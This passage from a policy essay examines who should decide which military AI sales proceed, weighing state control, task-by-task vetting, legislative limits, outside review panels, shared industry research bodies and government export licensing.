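*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) makes the government's case that a state should control when its military models change, what they refuse and which results can inform an operation. A supplier that can withdraw a model gains bargaining power even if it never does so. Wei and Shu propose putting replaceable models behind software that the state owns, so that a mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy. They did not test their design and keep some of its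 methods secret, but it is sensible for a military to avoid depending on one company.

Replaceable models would make it easier for a company to refuse some military work, because the government could switch suppliers without disrupting an operation, but they would also reduce the company's leverage. If the state kept all the logs, the company would know even less about how its model was used, unless the contract let an outside reviewer see the logs.

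A developer can reduce the risk of retaliation by stating its limits before the military depends on the model, avoiding case-by-case approvals, and offering an orderly handover. It cannot remove the risk, and competitors have little reason to take on the same risk by turning down the work. After its break with Anthropic, the Pentagon signed contracts with nearly all the other major AI companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud arm, according to Developments Today's *New Legislation Targets Autonomous Weapons*.

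#### Vetting tasks instead of units

A developer is unlikely to persuade its own government to exclude a particular squadron, but it could set conditions for each task. For example, it might supply a model for aircraft maintenance but refuse targeting work until the military had enough staff to investigate civilian deaths. This borrows the UN's idea of mitigating measures without asking the government to accept a company's judgment of individual officers.

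EFF has also applied its 2011 framework to American police, arguing that companies should investigate and audit customers at home as well as abroad. Vetting a city police department is easier than vetting armed forces, because the department has no power to declare a company a national security risk.

Employees with security clearances who see abuses within their own country need a lawful way to report them. A contract could confirm that they may go to an inspector general or to Congress, and require the government to tell the company when an investigation affects its product. The company would not learn the details, but it could ask for a suspension or refuse to supply the next model.

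A developer's published values for its models are no substitute for contract terms. Anthropic has a constitution that sets out how Claude should behave, but it told TIME that models deployed to the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) calls this "an extraordinary admission". A specialised military model may need different training, but outsiders then cannot assume it will refuse the same requests as the public version.

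#### Limits set by law

An elected legislature is better placed than a company to decide what its own armed forces may do. In June 2026, a draft Senate defence bill would have required human judgement over lethal force and banned the military from using AI to monitor or profile people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). These limits closely resemble Anthropic's two bans. If Congress passed them, they would bind the Pentagon no matter which company supplied the model.

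Another bill, the AWARE Act, would require the Pentagon to assess the risks of its AI systems every year and record the results in a ledger that is unclassified as far as possible. The ledger would note which systems foreign governments had used, according to VermontBiz's *Welch introduces new bill to examine risks of AI*. A developer could use it to learn whether foreign governments had used its model after the Pentagon bought it.

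Until such laws exist, companies have to decide what to supply. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use* argues that international standards require them to check for harm even when governments fail to protect people's rights.

### Who should make the decision

An AI company knows its model, controls the contract and can act within hours, so it is a good choice to impose an emergency freeze. But because it earns money by approving the sale, it is a poor choice to give final approval to a lucrative, risky customer.

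An outside panel of human rights lawyers, former officers and regional specialists could correct for this bias if it had the power to block a sale. Advice alone is not enough, as Google's Israeli contract showed. Members would need fixed terms so the company could not dismiss them after an unwelcome decision, and some would need security clearances. Even then, the company would choose the first members and could abolish the panel unless its legal structure prevented that.

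Developers could set up a shared industry body and pay for one research team instead of each investigating the same brigade. ICoCA offers a partial model, because its members accept a common code that bans torture and covers the use of force, and the association oversees their compliance. But it supervises security companies' own conduct, whereas an AI body would mostly have to investigate customers. The voluntary framework that UNIDIR is developing might provide common standards, though not a body to enforce them.

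Competition law limits what a shared body could do. If rival developers agreed to refuse the same army, a regulator or court could treat this as an illegal boycott, and a good motive would not automatically make it lawful. A safer design would let the body collect and publish evidence about units, while each developer made its own decision without discussing bids, prices or plans with the others. The Global Network Initiative likewise advises companies to learn from one another under antitrust protocols. Sharing evidence would save money and make refusals easier to justify, but a competitor could still take the contract.

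Only a state can require every developer in its territory to follow the same rule, and it has embassies and intelligence that companies lack. A law could require developers to get a licence from a state authority before selling any military AI service to a foreign force. The authority would check the human rights record of the unit receiving the service, even when the force buys it with its own money. This would close the gap that the Leahy laws leave for commercial sales.

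The weakness is that governments have allies to protect, as the State Department's handling of Israeli units shows. Deadlines would help, depending on when they began. According to *Democrats on House Arms Sales Task Force Introduce Bill*, the proposed Silver Shield programme would require a decision on a recipient's eligibility within 180 days of a finding that the recipient had used American weapons in serious violations. But officials could take years to make that finding, so an authority for AI sales would need a deadline that started when it received a credible allegation.

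For foreign customers, the strongest arrangement would require a state licence but leave the company free to refuse the sale. The state would stop the worst sales by every developer, and a company could still reject an abusive ally that the state had approved. An outside panel could decide disputed cases, using evidence from a shared research body.

This arrangement would not work when the customer is the developer's own government, because the licensing authority would answer to the same leaders as the army. In that case, the legislature should set the limits, and courts and independent inspectors should enforce them. The developer should decide only whether to supply the model and on what published terms.
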